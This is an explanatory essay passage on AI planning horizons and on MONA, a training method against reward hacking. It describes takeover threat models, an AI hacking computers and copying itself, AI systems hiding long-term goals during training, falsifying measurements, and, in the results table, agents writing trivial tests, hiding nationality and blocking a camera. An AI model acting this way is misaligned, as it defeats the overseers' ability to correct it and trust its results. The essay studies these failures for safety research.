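Money, information and open options are useful in many possible futures, so an agent can pursue them without a detailed forecast. Suppose the warehouse's customers will move either north or south within a year, and both are equally likely. A new building in the right place earns $100,000 and one in the wrong place loses $60,000, so building now earns $20,000 on average. Waiting a year costs $15,000 in lost business but guarantees the right choice, for a profit of $85,000. To see that waiting is better, the owner doesn't need to predict where the customers will go, only to know that the uncertainty will end.

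An agent can also make its surroundings more predictable. If the warehouse signs its largest customers to fixed monthly orders, it no longer has to forecast what they will buy.

A powerful AI could pursue a distant goal through simple steps. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning wouldn't make complex long-term plans, but would use the skills in which it did have an advantage, for example by hacking into computers and spreading copies of itself.

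Competitors limit these strategies by adapting. A rival may offer the warehouse's customers better terms, and the fixed orders may commit the warehouse to prices that later prove unfavorable. People would also respond if they saw an AI gathering money and computers. Another commenter expected people with AI advisers to beat an equally capable AI acting alone, because others would trust the people more.

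Long secret plans are fragile too. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected. If each of a plan's 20 stages has an independent 95% chance of escaping notice, the whole plan has only a 36% chance. Once people discover the plan, replanning may not help. Limited foresight is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an AI could carry out an elaborate conspiracy than to doubt that it could gradually acquire resources.

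### Can people rely on short-horizon AI?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, which supports the third premise. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, and the AI can't seize control of the rewards, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money. So the person can reach a long-term goal using an AI that has only short-term goals.

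Carlsmith writes that this could fail because some tasks may be too hard to check, someone could easily turn the system into a long-term planner, or training AI directly on long-term results may work better. Companies want profits next year, so they have a reason to train AI to pursue them.

Developers may also lengthen an AI's planning horizon by accident. Running a program and measuring the results is usually a better test than reading the code, but an AI rewarded for measured results has a reason to falsify the measurements. If people discover this weeks later and penalise it in training, the AI may learn not to falsify anything, or it may learn to avoid only the falsifications that people will eventually discover, which requires it to think weeks ahead. A commenter raised this possibility in the LessWrong discussion.

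Barak and Edelman think long-term goals are unlikely to emerge from short-term training unless they help with the training objective. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of human text. It could make its own text very predictable by writing "blah" over and over, since after about ten repetitions the next one is easy to predict. It doesn't, because its training never rewarded it for making later words easier to predict. The main reply is that an AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal might do well on short tasks to stop training from changing that goal. It would then behave the same in training as an AI without one. This is speculative, but it means that good behaviour on short tasks is weak evidence about an AI's goals.

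Training over long horizons is also hard, as Barak and Edelman point out. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts avoid dead ends for 100 steps, but only 0.004% do for 1,000. Researchers still train agents over multiple steps. In Filan's 2025 interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that multi-step training of language models had become much easier since his team started more than a year earlier. Liu and colleagues' household agent also improved greatly through practice on whole tasks.

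### A short horizon as a safety measure

Designers may want a short horizon even if the agent forecasts well, to stop it from learning harmful strategies that take several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes a way to do this.

They address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Suppose the warehouse program loses reward for recorded spoilage. One day it moves spoiled goods into a category that nobody counts. The move earns no reward that day, but the program can then over-order for months without a penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the later rewards to the earlier move, so the program would learn to repeat it.

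With MONA, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward in state s and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't count. The overseer doesn't have to discover the trick with the spoiled goods, but only to see no reason to approve of moving them. The agent can still learn to order stock for December in September, because the overseer understands why that is useful.

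The approval works like a value estimate based on the overseer's forecast rather than observed results. Edelman had considered a similar idea in the debate over the 2022 essay, calling an agent rewarded for predicted consequences a possible "middle ground" between short-term and long-term AI, though closer to long-term, in a LessWrong comment.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary RL let later rewards influence earlier actions.

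| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passes them | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the wording | About the best score possible without using nationality |
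| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | One box, as intended |

In the loan task's data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality also changed its decisions.

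The way the judge scored tests may partly explain the programming result. Filan pointed out that if the judge rewards only correctness, trivial tests should score as well as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the judge, a language model, probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, much as a person would.

Approval stops working if it depends on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result was used as the approval for the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

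### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan thought this example less damaging to MONA than it seems, because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's approval of its moves, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

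Good approval may also be hard to produce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original team's data, an ordinarily trained agent hacked its reward in the box-pushing task 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with exact approval never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned one, the best agent still never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain much of the drop.

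MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that lists the answers to the tests. And it can fail if the overseer correctly predicts a good result but doesn't notice the bad way the agent will achieve it. Lindner agreed with Filan that this could happen, for example if the approval came from a prediction market in which some traders had spotted the hack. He also said the team had not managed a realistic demonstration. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for systems whose strategies people can't reliably judge, not for the much less capable systems of early 2025.

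### When accuracy and safety recommend different horizons

A more accurate model lets an agent plan further ahead, but it doesn't make a badly specified reward safer. Farquhar and colleagues use this point to distinguish their work from that of Jiang and colleagues, who shortened the planning horizon to reduce overfitting. An agent with a perfect model can still hack its reward, and may do so more effectively.

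The table gives an invented example. The second column uses the rough 1/(4ε) rule for the best horizon, and the third is based on the assumption that more capable agents need fewer steps to carry out a hack.

| Model's error (ε) | Best horizon for accuracy | Steps needed for a hack | Longest horizon that meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 steps | 40 | 12 steps |
| 1% | 25 steps | 20 | 19 steps |
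| 0.5% | 50 steps | 10 | 9 steps |

With the worst model, the horizon that works best given its accuracy also happens to prevent the hack. A designer who lengthens the horizon as the model improves will lose this protection, perhaps without knowing it existed. In the box-pushing task, agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. But when the approval was noisy, they also needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so better oversight can reduce how much a short horizon hurts performance.

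The two aims also require different methods. A lower discount factor may be enough to limit the effect of forecast errors, but leaves some weight on distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is 30 steps away still counts as 42, which may be enough to make a hack worthwhile. For safety, Farquhar and colleagues ignore all rewards beyond a fixed cut-off. They warn that if the cut-off is longer than one step, later rewards can still affect earlier choices indirectly.

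Adding a learned value estimate at the end of a short rollout is often the best way to compensate for its length, but it can defeat the purpose of shortening the horizon for safety. If the agent learned the estimate from real rewards, the estimate includes the rewards from any hack the agent has found, even if they come long after the last simulated step.

Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. That depends on what the AI can do and how well people can check it, so a designer can't work out the length from forecast accuracy. Before letting the warehouse program plan 50 days ahead instead of 12, its designer should test whether the forecasts are good enough and, separately, whether the program could use the extra days to interfere with the records that determine its reward.
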